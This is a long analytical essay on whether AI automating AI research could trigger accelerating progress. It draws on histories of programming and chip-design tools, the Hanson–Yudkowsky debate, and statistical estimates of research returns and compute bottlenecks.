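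Doherty and Thadhani found that when computers responded faster, programmers worked faster but used about the same processor time for a given amount of software, so they used more computing each day. They concluded that computer centres would need more capacity to get the full benefit of faster response. AI companies face a similar problem if coding agents let researchers start more experiments.

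### Brooks and the work of deciding

Fred Brooks, who had managed large software projects at IBM, argued in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) that shortening the response time of time-sharing systems stops helping once it falls below about a tenth of a second, because people no longer notice the delay. He thought most programming tools had a similar limit.

Brooks divided the difficulties of software into two kinds. Accidental difficulties come from the tools of the day, such as slow computers and awkward languages. Essential difficulties come from working out precisely what the program must do and how its parts fit together. Brooks thought the hard part was "deciding what to say, not saying it". A better language makes it easier to write an overtime rule into a payroll program, but someone still has to find out what the rule is and how it applies to a night shift on a public holiday.

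Brooks predicted that no single development would improve software productivity, reliability or simplicity tenfold within a decade. By Amdahl's law, tools that remove only accidental work, meaning work not inherent to software itself, could bring a tenfold gain only if that work made up more than nine-tenths of the total. Brooks doubted that it still did, because earlier tools had already removed so much of it. He reported that most observers credited high-level languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity, but he expected later languages to bring less because the remaining accidental difficulties were smaller.

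Brooks's prediction seems to have held for the decade it covered. Object-oriented programming, which he considered the most promising of the new techniques, became widespread, but few people credit it with a tenfold gain. The prediction can't be tested strictly, because there is no agreed measure of software productivity over such a period. Brooks still expected many innovations together to bring a tenfold gain, and he thought the most radical way to save work was to buy software instead of writing it. If a thousand companies use the same payroll program, they don't each have to write their own. Shared and freely available software has since spread this benefit far more widely.

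Expressing a program and deciding what it should do are also less separate than Brooks assumed in his calculation. He believed that clients cannot fully specify a program until they have tried some versions of it, so he recommended building quick prototypes. A tool that makes each version quicker to build therefore also helps people decide what they want. The Portsmouth programmers, for instance, explored more possible solutions than usual when the computer responded faster. Faster writing and testing can therefore reduce some of the essential work, and the limit Brooks calculated may be too low.

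AI tools weaken Brooks's argument more directly because they also attempt the deciding, which he considered the essential work. Brooks did consider the AI of the 1980s. He thought its most valuable contribution would be to give inexperienced programmers the knowledge of the best ones, through systems of rules that experts supplied. His limit assumes that people do the essential work, so it does not apply to any part that an AI system can do. People still set most research goals at AI companies, so his argument still partly applies to today's tools.

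AI research may be easier to automate in this respect than business software. Only the client can say whether a payroll program does what they wanted, but an AI system can often measure for itself whether a change to a training method has reduced the error, although it has to run an experiment to do so. Brooks treated lack of computer time as an accidental difficulty, since a faster computer would give the same answer sooner. In AI research, however, running experiments on computers is how researchers find out whether an idea is any good. A better coding tool can't remove the need for experiments, even if it helps researchers choose which ones are worth running.

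### Libraries for neural networks

Programming has already become much less work for neural network researchers once before. Training a network means making many small changes to its parameters to reduce its error. This requires derivatives, which measure how much the error would change if each parameter changed slightly. Well into the 2000s, many researchers worked out the formulas for these derivatives by hand, coded them and checked the code for mistakes. A new network design could require much of this work again.

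Automatic differentiation calculates the derivatives of a neural network's error, so researchers don't have to derive them by hand. As the computer calculates the error, it records each elementary operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. It then goes back through the record and applies the chain rule at each step. One backward pass gives the derivatives for every parameter, and typically takes a few times as much computation as calculating the error once. Changing one parameter at a time and measuring the effect would take about a million calculations of the error for a network with a million parameters.

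The Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa described the backward method in 1970, but it became routine in AI research much later, through free libraries such as Theano, TensorFlow and PyTorch. These libraries also include code for running networks on GPUs. A researcher can now try a new kind of layer by changing a few lines and starting a run. The slow steps are then waiting for the run to finish and working out why the result was good or bad.

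The time these libraries saved does not seem to have been measured in a way comparable to the measurements from General Motors or IBM. AI progressed quickly in the 2010s as the libraries spread, but the number of researchers, the supply of chips and funding were also growing quickly. The libraries also created little feedback of their own, because a network that recognised photographs could not help anyone write the next version of PyTorch. Coding agents can help with this, so the libraries may now be part of a feedback loop that did not exist when people first adopted them.

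### Chips that help to design chips

Chip design has had a feedback loop for decades, because design software needs fast computers and the chips it helps to design make computers faster. Engineers drew the layout of early microprocessors largely by hand, which was possible because Intel's first, released in 1971, had only about 2,300 transistors. A chip with billions of transistors is too complex to draw by hand, so engineers now describe what the chip should do, and software turns the description into circuits, places and connects the components, and simulates the result.

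Doherty and Thadhani describe an IBM experiment that measured a small part of this loop. Engineers used graphics terminals to plan the wiring of circuit cards, in sessions that differed mainly in the computer's response time. When response time fell from 0.6 to 0.25 seconds, the average task time fell from 82 to 66 minutes at one laboratory and from 36 to 23.5 minutes at another. A computer that responded 2.4 times as fast therefore made the engineers 1.24 and 1.53 times as fast at the two laboratories. If the trend had continued in a straight line, the task would still have taken about 55 and 14.5 minutes with a computer that responded instantly.

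In these tests, a 1 per cent faster response made the design work roughly a quarter to a half of a per cent faster. This effect is larger than β for chips, which is about 0.19. The loop would therefore have been strong enough for progress to accelerate if computers had responded faster in proportion to chip density, all chip research had benefited as much as wiring did, and the benefit had continued. Each of those conditions is doubtful. The benefit could not continue because an instant response cannot get any faster, and much chip research concerns materials and manufacturing, where quicker terminals help much less.

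Better design software shortened waits and let each engineer design more, but the number of transistors on a chip grew faster than engineers' output. In the late 1990s, the industry consortium Sematech published an often-quoted estimate that the number of transistors on a chip was growing by 58 per cent a year, while the number that one engineer could design in a month was growing by 21 per cent. At those rates, a design team would have to grow about 14-fold in ten years to design each new chip in the same time, compared with almost a hundredfold if the tools had not improved at all. Companies avoided much of this growth by reusing blocks of earlier designs and filling more of each chip with memory, which repeats a simple pattern.

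The tools therefore helped keep Moore's law going, but chip density grew at a roughly steady rate while research effort rose 18-fold. This fits the claim that progress can stay fast for as long as outside inputs keep growing. The 18-fold figure understates the increase in effort because it does not count how much more computing a dollar could buy by 2014. Including the tools' growing power would raise that figure for the same growth in density, which would make β higher than 0.19.

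As design tools improved, other steps took up more of the time. Engineers have to check that a design works before they send it to the factory, because a mistake can delay the chip by months, and larger chips have many more ways to fail. Making the chip then takes weeks or months even if the design is perfect. Faster design software doesn't shorten that wait, although it can reduce how many times a company has to go through it.

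### What Hanson and Yudkowsky concluded

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether an AI system could improve itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. Both drew on the history of computing tools.

Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which claims to have found tools so good at improving one another that it will soon take over much of the world economy. He doubted that anyone should invest in it. He compared UberTool to the work of Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse and in 1968 demonstrated linked documents and shared on-screen editing. Engelbart wanted his team to use its tools to build better tools, and he was right about many of the tools that would matter, but his team did not get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson concluded that progress usually comes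 from many innovations in many places, which spread and build on one another, and he expected the same of AI.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak to be a fair test, because a mouse makes it easier to edit a document but does not improve the brain of the person who has to think of what to write. He also argued that engineers who design a faster chip still think at the same speed, unlike the AI researchers in Solomonoff's example, who run on the computers they improve. He expected AI to be different from earlier tools because it could improve the system that does the thinking.

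They were partly answering different questions. Engelbart's story is good evidence that a team with better tools may fail to pull ahead, because ideas spread. The neural network libraries, which their developers gave away, are another example. But progress can accelerate across a whole field without any one company pulling ahead, and Yudkowsky's objection is strong when the question is whether the field speeds up. In all of these cases, people still did most of the thinking, so the cases provide little evidence about a tool that takes over nearly all of it.

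The record also has no comparison group, because nobody can observe a computing industry that developed without Fortran, time-sharing or design software but was otherwise the same. The steady growth of chip density could mean that the tools added little, or that they added a great deal but only just offset the growing difficulty of the work. Hanson could take it as evidence that better tools do not cause explosive progress, while Yudkowsky could attribute it to people still being part of the process.

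Hanson's lesson applies best while people still choose the goals and experiments take as long as before, because AI tools then have much the same limits as Fortran and time-sharing had. It would apply less well if AI systems also chose the goals, but they would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

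## Estimates of returns to research in software and AI

The histories of Fortran and chip-design software show how much these tools helped, but not whether the gains could have sustained themselves. That depends on r, the returns to research effort, which can be estimated from historical data for several kinds of software. Most central estimates are above 1, the threshold at which progress speeds up once AI supplies all the research effort, but the estimate with the best data is slightly below 1.

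### Comparing two growth rates

Estimating r requires measures of progress and effort. For software, progress usually means a fall in the computing needed for a given result, and effort might be the number of people publishing in the field. The quickest method, which follows from Jones's equation, is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. If a program's efficiency doubles every 12 months and the number of researchers doubles every 18, r is 18 ÷ 12, or 1.5.

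This shortcut is reliable only if efficiency and effort have both been growing steadily for a long time. In a young field, efficiency can grow much faster than effort because it started from such a low level. Suppose λ and β are both 1, so r is 1. Efficiency and effort both start at 1, effort grows by 20 per cent a year, and each unit of effort adds one point of efficiency a year.

| Years since the start | Research effort | Efficiency | r according to the shortcut |
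|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 8.4 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 27 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 38 | 188 | 1.4 |

The true value is 1 throughout, but the shortcut's estimate is more than double that after five years and still well above it after twenty. The first year's research doubles the field's efficiency, while the twentieth year's adds only about 21 per cent, which is close to the growth rate of effort. Comparing growth in the twentieth year alone would therefore give nearly the right answer. The shortcut can also give too low a figure, for example when a field has just hired many people whose work has not yet produced results.

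Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, avoid the shortcut where they have enough data. They add random variation to Jones's equation, because real progress is uneven, and find the λ and β that make the observed data most probable. This works only if effort and progress don't simply rise together. In the US economy data, their correlation was 0.974, so 67 years of figures gave only about as much information as three independent observations for telling λ and β apart.

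The ratio, r, is easier to estimate. For the US economy it came out at about 0.25, close to the 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues had found. But Erdil and colleagues also tested whether the data showed that research effort affected productivity at all. If it had no effect, evidence this strong would still appear about 13 per cent of the time, which is too often to rule out that possibility. There are good reasons to believe that research raises productivity, but these data add little to them. Erdil and colleagues think a similar criticism applies to the other industries that Bloom and colleagues studied.

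### Stockfish

Stockfish is a free chess program that volunteers have improved for years. They submit proposed changes to a public system called Fishtest, which uses donated computers to play many games between the changed version and the current one. Trying an idea therefore takes little effort, and the result is usually clear. Fishtest also records every test, so researchers can count the ideas tried as well as the people involved.

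Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests per day. They measured progress by converting the program's gains in Elo rating, the standard scale of chess strength, into the increase in computer speed that would have produced the same gains. In their conversion, about 99 Elo points equal a doubling of speed. They had 255 measurements of efficiency from 2013 to 2024.

The estimates were 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β, so r is about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 and a 90 per cent interval of roughly 0.58 to 1.07. Doubling the number of tests raised the rate of discovery by about 31 per cent, and each doubling of efficiency cut the growth from a given number of tests by about 28 per cent. The effect of research effort was statistically clear, unlike in the US economy.

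The low value of λ is a reason not to assume that ten times as many experiments will produce ten times as many improvements. Stockfish's developers could already test changes easily, and testing twice as many brought less than a third more progress. The additional tests may have gone to weaker ideas, or to small variations on the same one. Speeding up every step of the research, including thinking of the ideas, would avoid this limit.

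With an r of 0.83, progress would slow but not stop. If Stockfish could do its own research, with effort rising in proportion to its efficiency, each doubling would take about 6 per cent longer than the one before. After a thousandfold improvement, progress would continue at 56 per cent of its original pace.

For Stockfish, the shortcut of dividing efficiency growth (55 per cent a year) by testing growth (23 per cent a year) would have given an r of about 2.4. But if r is 0.83, testing that grows by 23 per cent a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 per cent a year in the long run. Like the young field in the table, Stockfish was improving faster than its growth in testing could support in the long run.

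The better estimate also has problems. Stockfish improved suddenly in 2020, when it began to evaluate positions with a small neural network. The technique came from computer shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and the Fishtest data don't include the work of inventing it. People may also lend more computers when the program is improving quickly, which would make testing look more effective than it is. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the model to the first four-fifths of the data and predicted the rest, including the number of tests improved the prediction only slightly.

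Chess programming is also an imperfect guide to AI research. A chess developer can test a change on the whole program, while an AI researcher usually has to guess from a small model how a large one will behave. Epoch AI, where all three authors worked, says that if AI research resembles chess programming, the result is weak evidence against a runaway acceleration.

### Estimates from a single growth rate

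Few kinds of software have a record as detailed as Stockfish's. For four others, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over many years, and they measured effort by counting authors in OpenAlex, a database of publications. One average is not enough to determine λ and β, so they started with a wide range of possible values, in which r had a 90 per cent chance of lying between 0.03 and 37.5, and updated this range using the observed growth.

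| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Authors doubled about every | Central estimate of r | 90% interval | Probability that r is below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 13 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | about 13% |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 18 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | about 22% |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 8 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | under 5% |
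| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | about 45% |

The doubling times for authors come from the paper's shortcut estimates, and the probabilities come from interpolating between its published percentiles. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, and efficiency here means how much practice the system needs, not how much computing. SAT solvers work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule for a fleet of lorries.

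SAT solvers have a high r because they kept improving while the number of authors grew slowly. But their doubling time is a rough inference that combines the usual two-year doubling time for hardware with a finding that better software helped at least as much as better hardware. Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess estimate than to any of these four because the chess data are much better.

The intervals also leave out some of the uncertainty, because they depend on Jones's equation being right and the number of authors being a good measure of effort. A single growth rate is not enough to test either assumption, and it gives very little information about λ alone. For computer vision, the central estimate of λ is 1.41, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.29 to 6.02. The strange value of 1.40 in the 17-month calculation comes from estimates of this kind, so it is poor evidence that researchers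 make one another more productive as their numbers grow.

In 2025, Ho and Whitfill applied the same method to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, measuring effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models.

| Field | 90% interval for r | Probability that r is below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.73–2.09 | roughly a fifth |
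| Reinforcement learning | 0.38–2.71 | roughly a third |
| Language models | 1.07–3.21 | under 5% |

Chan and colleagues give these intervals without saying which field each belongs to. The interval for language models is certain, because Ho and Whitfill say that it lies entirely above 1. The assignment of the others follows the order in which they discuss the fields, and it fits the earlier study, where reinforcement learning also had a wider interval than computer vision. The probabilities for those fields are approximate and come from fitting simple bell-shaped curves to the intervals.

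All three results rely on the same equation, the same kind of paper count and the assumption that progress was steady, so they are not independent evidence that r is above 1. If papers are a bad measure of research effort, all three could be wrong in the same direction.

### What to count as effort

Counting papers in one field misses work that the field borrows from elsewhere. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which let information skip over layers of a neural network. These connections are standard in language models, but the idea drew heavily on work in computer vision. Bloom and colleagues gave up on studying the falling price of light for the same reason, because so many kinds of research had contributed to it, from electric generators to LEDs.

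The choice can change r greatly. In the computer vision figures above, efficiency doubled every nine months and the number of authors doubled every 13 months. If the relevant research included older, slower-growing fields and doubled only every two years, the shortcut would give an r of about 2.7. If that research doubled every nine months, r would be 1.

A count of papers or authors also leaves out computing, and AI researchers typically had far more of it in 2022 than in 2012. Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second estimate for language models, using OpenAI's staff and computing between 2022 and 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and computing about 3.7-fold. They gave computing two-thirds of the weight, based on its share of research spending, so total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. They assumed efficiency grew about threefold a year over the same period. Dividing the growth rate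 of efficiency by that of effort gives an r of about 0.95, half their estimate from counting papers.

This figure may be too low, because OpenAI also uses ideas from universities, where staff and computing have probably grown more slowly. However, it is too high for judging whether acceleration could sustain itself on a fixed stock of chips, because only the labour part of research effort would then grow. Under a standard assumption about how labour and computing combine, Ho and Whitfill calculate that all their estimates of r would then fall to about a third of their value, and so below 1. The evidence on whether computing limits research this much is mixed.

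### What to count as progress

The other half of the calculation is no more certain. In their report for Forethought, Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times software doubles when the total research done to date doubles. They conclude that r is probably above 1, based mainly on the computer vision estimate of about 1.4 and on early work at Epoch AI suggesting that r for language models was at least as high.

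Eth and Davidson's six-month doubling time for AI software is a compromise. A 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues found that the computing needed to train a language model of a given ability halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The cost of running a model of a given ability had halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, although some of that drop came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson also thought that measures of efficiency left out the more important part of progress, since AI has become useful mainly by doing new things rather than doing old things more cheaply.

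Davidson explained in an online comment why he would adjust such estimates downwards. AI researchers have gained far more computing power every few years, and each increase may have made easy ideas workable that were not before. On a fixed stock of chips, new ideas would stop becoming available this way. As a rough correction, he compared two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI had found that efficiency doubled every nine months, but OpenAI, which held the level of performance fixed, had found that it doubled every 16 months. He therefore multiplied his estimate of r, which was 3, by 9/16 and got about 1.7.

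The same correction would lower the computer vision estimate from 1.44 to 0.81. This adjustment is crude, since the two measurements covered different years and differed in other ways. But Eth and Davidson relied on computer vision more than any other example, and whether it is above the threshold depends on how progress is measured.

Davidson also expected returns to diminish more steeply as software improves. He assumed that software could become about ten billion times better before reaching physical limits, and that r would fall by the same amount with each tenfold improvement, reaching zero at those limits. Starting from 1.7, r would drop below 1 after a further improvement of about 10,000-fold. Progress would have accelerated a great deal by then, so a large explosion is possible even if r falls.

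### From twofold to twentyfold a year

Measurements of progress in language models differ even more. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects the main estimates of how much less computing it takes each year to train a model of given ability. Ho and colleagues put the gain at about threefold a year in a 2024 study and about sixfold in a 2025 study, while Aaron Scher's overall judgement in 2025 was about twentyfold. Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with older and newer methods instead of comparing published models, and their results imply a gain of about 2.2-fold. The article's own guess, which is not necessarily Epoch AI's view, is about tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold.

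The table shows the value of r each estimate would imply if research effort grew at the rate Ho and Whitfill calculated from OpenAI's staff and computing.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Range given | r with OpenAI's growth in effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.2 times | – | 0.7 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 | 0.95 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 2 to 50 | 1.6 |
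| Best guess of the article's author | 10 times | 2 to 50 | 2.0 |
| Scher | 20 times | 2 to 200 | 2.6 |

The choice of estimate alone can put r above or below 1. The author's range of 2 to 50 times a year would put r anywhere from 0.6 to 3.4. Because r depends on the number of doublings, moving from threefold to tenfold a year only roughly doubles it. The author expects a several-fold increase, which is more than this calculation supports.

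Using the same rate of progress throughout a calculation also matters. Chan and colleagues start their 17-month calculation with a doubling every 4.5 months, or a little over sixfold progress a year, but the estimate of r for language models that went into their averages assumes threefold. If progress is sixfold, r for language models should be higher and the acceleration faster. If it is threefold, the first doubling should take longer.

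The estimates differ so much partly because companies rarely publish how much computing they used to train a model. Some comparisons rest on a handful of models, and one such comparison implied a 30,000-fold gain per year. Statistical models can use more data but need stronger assumptions. The 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time, which is clearly false, and Whitfill has argued that correcting this could cut the estimated growth rate to as little as a ninth. Developers also train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, so measured progress may exceed progress on other tasks.

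The Epoch AI article still describes a gain of several times a year as likely, because different methods and individual cases point to it. For example, gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025, does much better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge, although it took about as much computing to train. That comparison implies a two- to fivefold gain a year.

Most of the estimates leave out much of the progress in post-training, the stage after pretraining. According to the Epoch AI article, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, needed roughly a tenth of the training compute to get the same results on some science and mathematics tests. Anthropic has put the gain from post-training at about threefold a year, but did not explain its reasoning. Leaving out post-training gains lowers the estimate based on OpenAI's inputs, because those inputs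 include the staff and compute the company uses for post-training. If post-training did multiply the threefold yearly gain from pretraining by another three, total progress would be ninefold a year and r would be about 1.9.

### Better methods or better data

GPT-2 appeared in 2019, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model almost six years later. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, the methods behind V3 would be about a million times more efficient than those behind GPT-2. The two models seem too similar for that. V3 has a more efficient internal design and several other improvements, but both are Transformers that learn by predicting text.

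Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that most of the gain came from better data, according to the Epoch AI article. Early language models learned from largely unsorted web pages. Developers now filter and rewrite their training text, choose the mixture carefully, and use other models to generate material that teaches the skills they want. They also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic have data budgets in the billions.

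Distillation uses a large model's output as data to train a smaller model to imitate it. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance and needed only 3 per cent of the computing to train. By the usual measure, that is a gain of more than thirtyfold. But this excludes the computing used to train the larger model, without which DistilBERT could not have existed. Distillation reduces the computing needed to reach an existing level of ability, which helps a company run more automated researchers, but it does much less to produce a model better than the best one so far.

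Data probably can't account for all of the measured progress, because some of the studies that found very rapid progress tried to exclude distilled models and models trained on artificial data. Part of the gain may also come from methods that help only at large scale, in which case the measured progress in software partly reflects growth in computing.

If Millidge is right, the estimates of r have counted the wrong effort, because the people who write and check training examples, and the companies that employ them, mostly don't publish papers. Spending on their work has grown very quickly, so including it would probably make effort grow faster and r smaller. Better data could still make acceleration easier, since AI systems can already write practice problems and check many of the answers. The Epoch AI article speculates that better training tasks alone might keep the feedback loop going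 on a fixed stock of chips, but leaves open how far this is possible.

The existing records are unlikely to settle this, because new methods, better data and more computing all arrived together. Ho and Whitfill think controlled experiments would now be more useful than further statistical work on the same figures. For example, researchers could train models using 2019 methods on 2025 data, and 2025 methods on 2019 data, with the same amount of computing each time. This would show how much of the progress came from data, although results from small models might not hold for the largest ones.

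## How far compute and training time limit faster research

The standard equation treats research effort as a single quantity, but AI can supply only part of it. If the stock of chips is fixed, better software can add researchers but not the chips they need to test their ideas. How much this limits progress depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments.

Suppose a lab gets ten times as many researchers, human or AI, but no more compute for experiments. The researchers might be able to run fewer experiments by designing each one better or rejecting bad ideas without testing them. If this works well, researchers and compute are what economists call substitutes. But if every idea has to pass a test of a certain size, most of the new ideas have to wait for compute, and the two are complements.

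The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how easily one input can replace the other. The table applies the standard formula to a lab where both inputs start out equally important.

| σ | Research effort with 10 times the researchers | With 1,000 times the researchers | With unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (strong substitutes) | 4.6 times | 330 times | unlimited |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | unlimited |
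| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 time | 1 time | 1 time |

If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits how much extra research effort can add. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, find that with σ above 1, the feedback loop accelerates progress on a fixed stock of chips if r is above 1, as in the standard equation. With σ below 1, progress keeps accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that each advance makes the next proportional gain easier. They find this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI. The calculation in the last section that cut r to a third assumed a σ of exactly 1.

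### Two answers from the same records

Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ from the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They collected 27 yearly observations of staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and training compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If companies responded by buying far more compute per employee, they could presumably use it in place of people.

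This method gives an elasticity of substitution between labour and computing (σ) of 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. A 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of computing was associated with about 2.6 per cent more computing per employee.

But researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, using the number of such experiments a company can run as the input, and found a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that researchers and experiments are perfect complements.

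The answers differ because the largest training runs grew faster than computing got cheaper. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper while the largest run uses a hundred times as much of it. An experiment a tenth the size of the largest run then costs ten times as much as before, so a lab that buys a hundred times as much computing can run only as many of these experiments as it used to. If research depends on the total amount of computing, the lab bought more of something that had become cheaper. If research depends on the number of large experiments, the lab paid ten times as much for each one and still ran the same number, which suggests that it couldn't do without them.

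Neither estimate is reliable. The staff numbers include people who don't do research, and many of the wages come from job adverts and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing in training runs, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant in their data, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

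The first estimate is also fragile. It falls to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1, if computing is priced differently. In theory, that rules out endless acceleration, but a lab could still increase its research effort a great deal before reaching the ceiling, which would be about 300 times the starting level if both inputs were equally important. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

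### Why efficient algorithms may not help

Better algorithms don't let a lab run more experiments if each test must stay in proportion to the largest training run. A test of a fixed size would need less computing, but it would become less informative as the largest run improved. Suppose a lab has enough computing for 50 experiments a year, each a tenth of the size of its largest training run, and a new method doubles efficiency. The lab uses the method in its largest run too, and gets a better model from the same computing. A test a tenth of that size still takes as much computing as before, so the lab can still run only 50 a year.

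The lab could instead run 100 smaller tests, each producing a model as good as last year's test models. But each test would be a twentieth of the size of the largest run, and researchers would learn less from them if tests have to be near the frontier.

The limit therefore depends on how small a useful test can be. If a lab can predict accurately from tests a thousandth the size of its largest run, it can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-sized experiment. Whitfill and Wu include this advantage in their model, but note that a fixed advantage doesn't affect whether progress accelerates. For progress to accelerate, useful tests would have to keep shrinking. If experiments were the only limit and r were 1.39, as in the 17-month calculation, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency would have to shrink the smallest useful test by about 40 per cent.

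### Where the computing goes

AI companies spend heavily on computing that never goes into a released model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, of which the final training runs of released models cost only about $500 million. The total is based on press reports of figures OpenAI had shown investors, which included $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research. The research cost had been spread over several years, so Epoch AI assumed two years and counted $2 billion. The largest final run was probably GPT-4.5's, for which Epoch AI estimates 40,000 to 100,000 GPUs running for 90 to 165 days.

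Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares these figures with estimates of what it cost to train the companies' released models.

| Company | Spending on research and training compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
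| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The remainder includes generating artificial training data and training models that the companies never released, as well as experiments. The shares measure money, and experiments probably account for a smaller share of the calculations, because chips sit idle while researchers fix failed jobs or wait between runs.

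Epoch AI concludes that copying what works has not been enough to remove the cost of experiments for companies behind the leaders. Copying might still reduce the number of experiments they need. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits this, but Z.ai's share does not, and about 40 per cent of MiniMax's estimated training cost is a rough guess about one video model.

Whitfill and Wu's data assume that research used a third as much compute as final training runs, but Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI imply that it used about nine times as much. This discrepancy would change their estimates of σ only if the ratio of research to training compute shifted over the decade.

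Labs spend heavily on experiments, so if a lab automated all the thinking, experiments would still be a very large input that software alone could not expand. This spending doesn't settle whether experiments are indispensable, because a lab keeps buying them as long as they are worth their price, even if better thinking could replace some of them.

Companies can still buy more compute. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on it in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. The largest training runs also don't have to grow as fast as total compute. OpenAI had used about 100 times more training compute for each new generation of GPT, but Epoch AI describes GPT-5 as an exception. That left more compute available relative to the size of a training run. Spending can't keep growing like this indefinitely. AI investment is already approaching $1 trillion a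 year, and Epoch AI thinks that continued scaling would require dramatic economic changes.

### Improvements that depend on scale

Growing compute may also explain much of the past progress in algorithms. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that training efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions were responsible by training small models with old and new methods and comparing how much compute each needed to reach the same error.

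In the smallest tests, all the improvements together reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9. Adding published estimates for untested methods still left the total below 100-fold. The researchers therefore checked whether the improvements were worth more at larger scales, using three designs with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. One was an LSTM, the kind of network that was standard for language before the Transformer appeared in 2017. The other two were Transformers, one with components from around 2017 and one with modern components.

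The two Transformers improved at almost the same rate as the researchers added computing, so the modern components saved about the same proportion of computing at every size. The LSTM improved more slowly. On the fitted curves, halving the avoidable part of the error takes about 1,700 times the computing with a modern Transformer and about 31,000 times with an LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. At the amounts of computing developers used in 2017, the curves imply about a 77-fold saving.

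Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to the scale of 2023. They attributed a 352-fold gain to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. A better balance between model size and training data multiplied that gain by 3.7, and everything else they counted multiplied it by another 2.6. The total is about 3,360-fold, or nearly 12 doublings. More than ten of those doublings came from the first two changes, whose value depends on scale. With about a millionth of the compute, the total gain over the period might have been only 20-fold.

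The exact figures are uncertain because the curves extrapolate to more than 10,000 times the compute used in the largest test. If the difference between the LSTM and Transformer slopes were 25 per cent smaller or larger, the total would range from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold, but the two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of the total. The experiments also left out better data and post-training, which may explain part of the gap between 3,360 and 22,000.

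If the general finding is right, some measured progress in algorithms needs no new ideas. A company that used the same modern design every year and only added compute would appear to improve its algorithms by about 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, because the design's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. It would show no improvement if the baseline were an ordinary Transformer.

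This part of progress would end if compute stopped growing, which is another reason to lower past estimates of r when applying them to a fixed stock of chips. Gundlach and colleagues add that new methods would be harder to discover, since some may have benefits that can be measured only at a scale that a lab with fixed compute can't reach. But progress wouldn't fall back to the rate they found in tiny models. A lab that stopped adding chips today would still have far more compute than anyone had in 2017, and could use any new design that works better at today's scale.

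In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large scales, but explain it differently. Companies expected to have more compute every year, so researchers looked for methods that would use it well. They had little reason to look for methods suited to a fixed amount, and could not have tested methods that needed far more compute than they had. If compute stopped growing, people or AI systems might look for and find ways to get more from small training runs, as some university labs already do.

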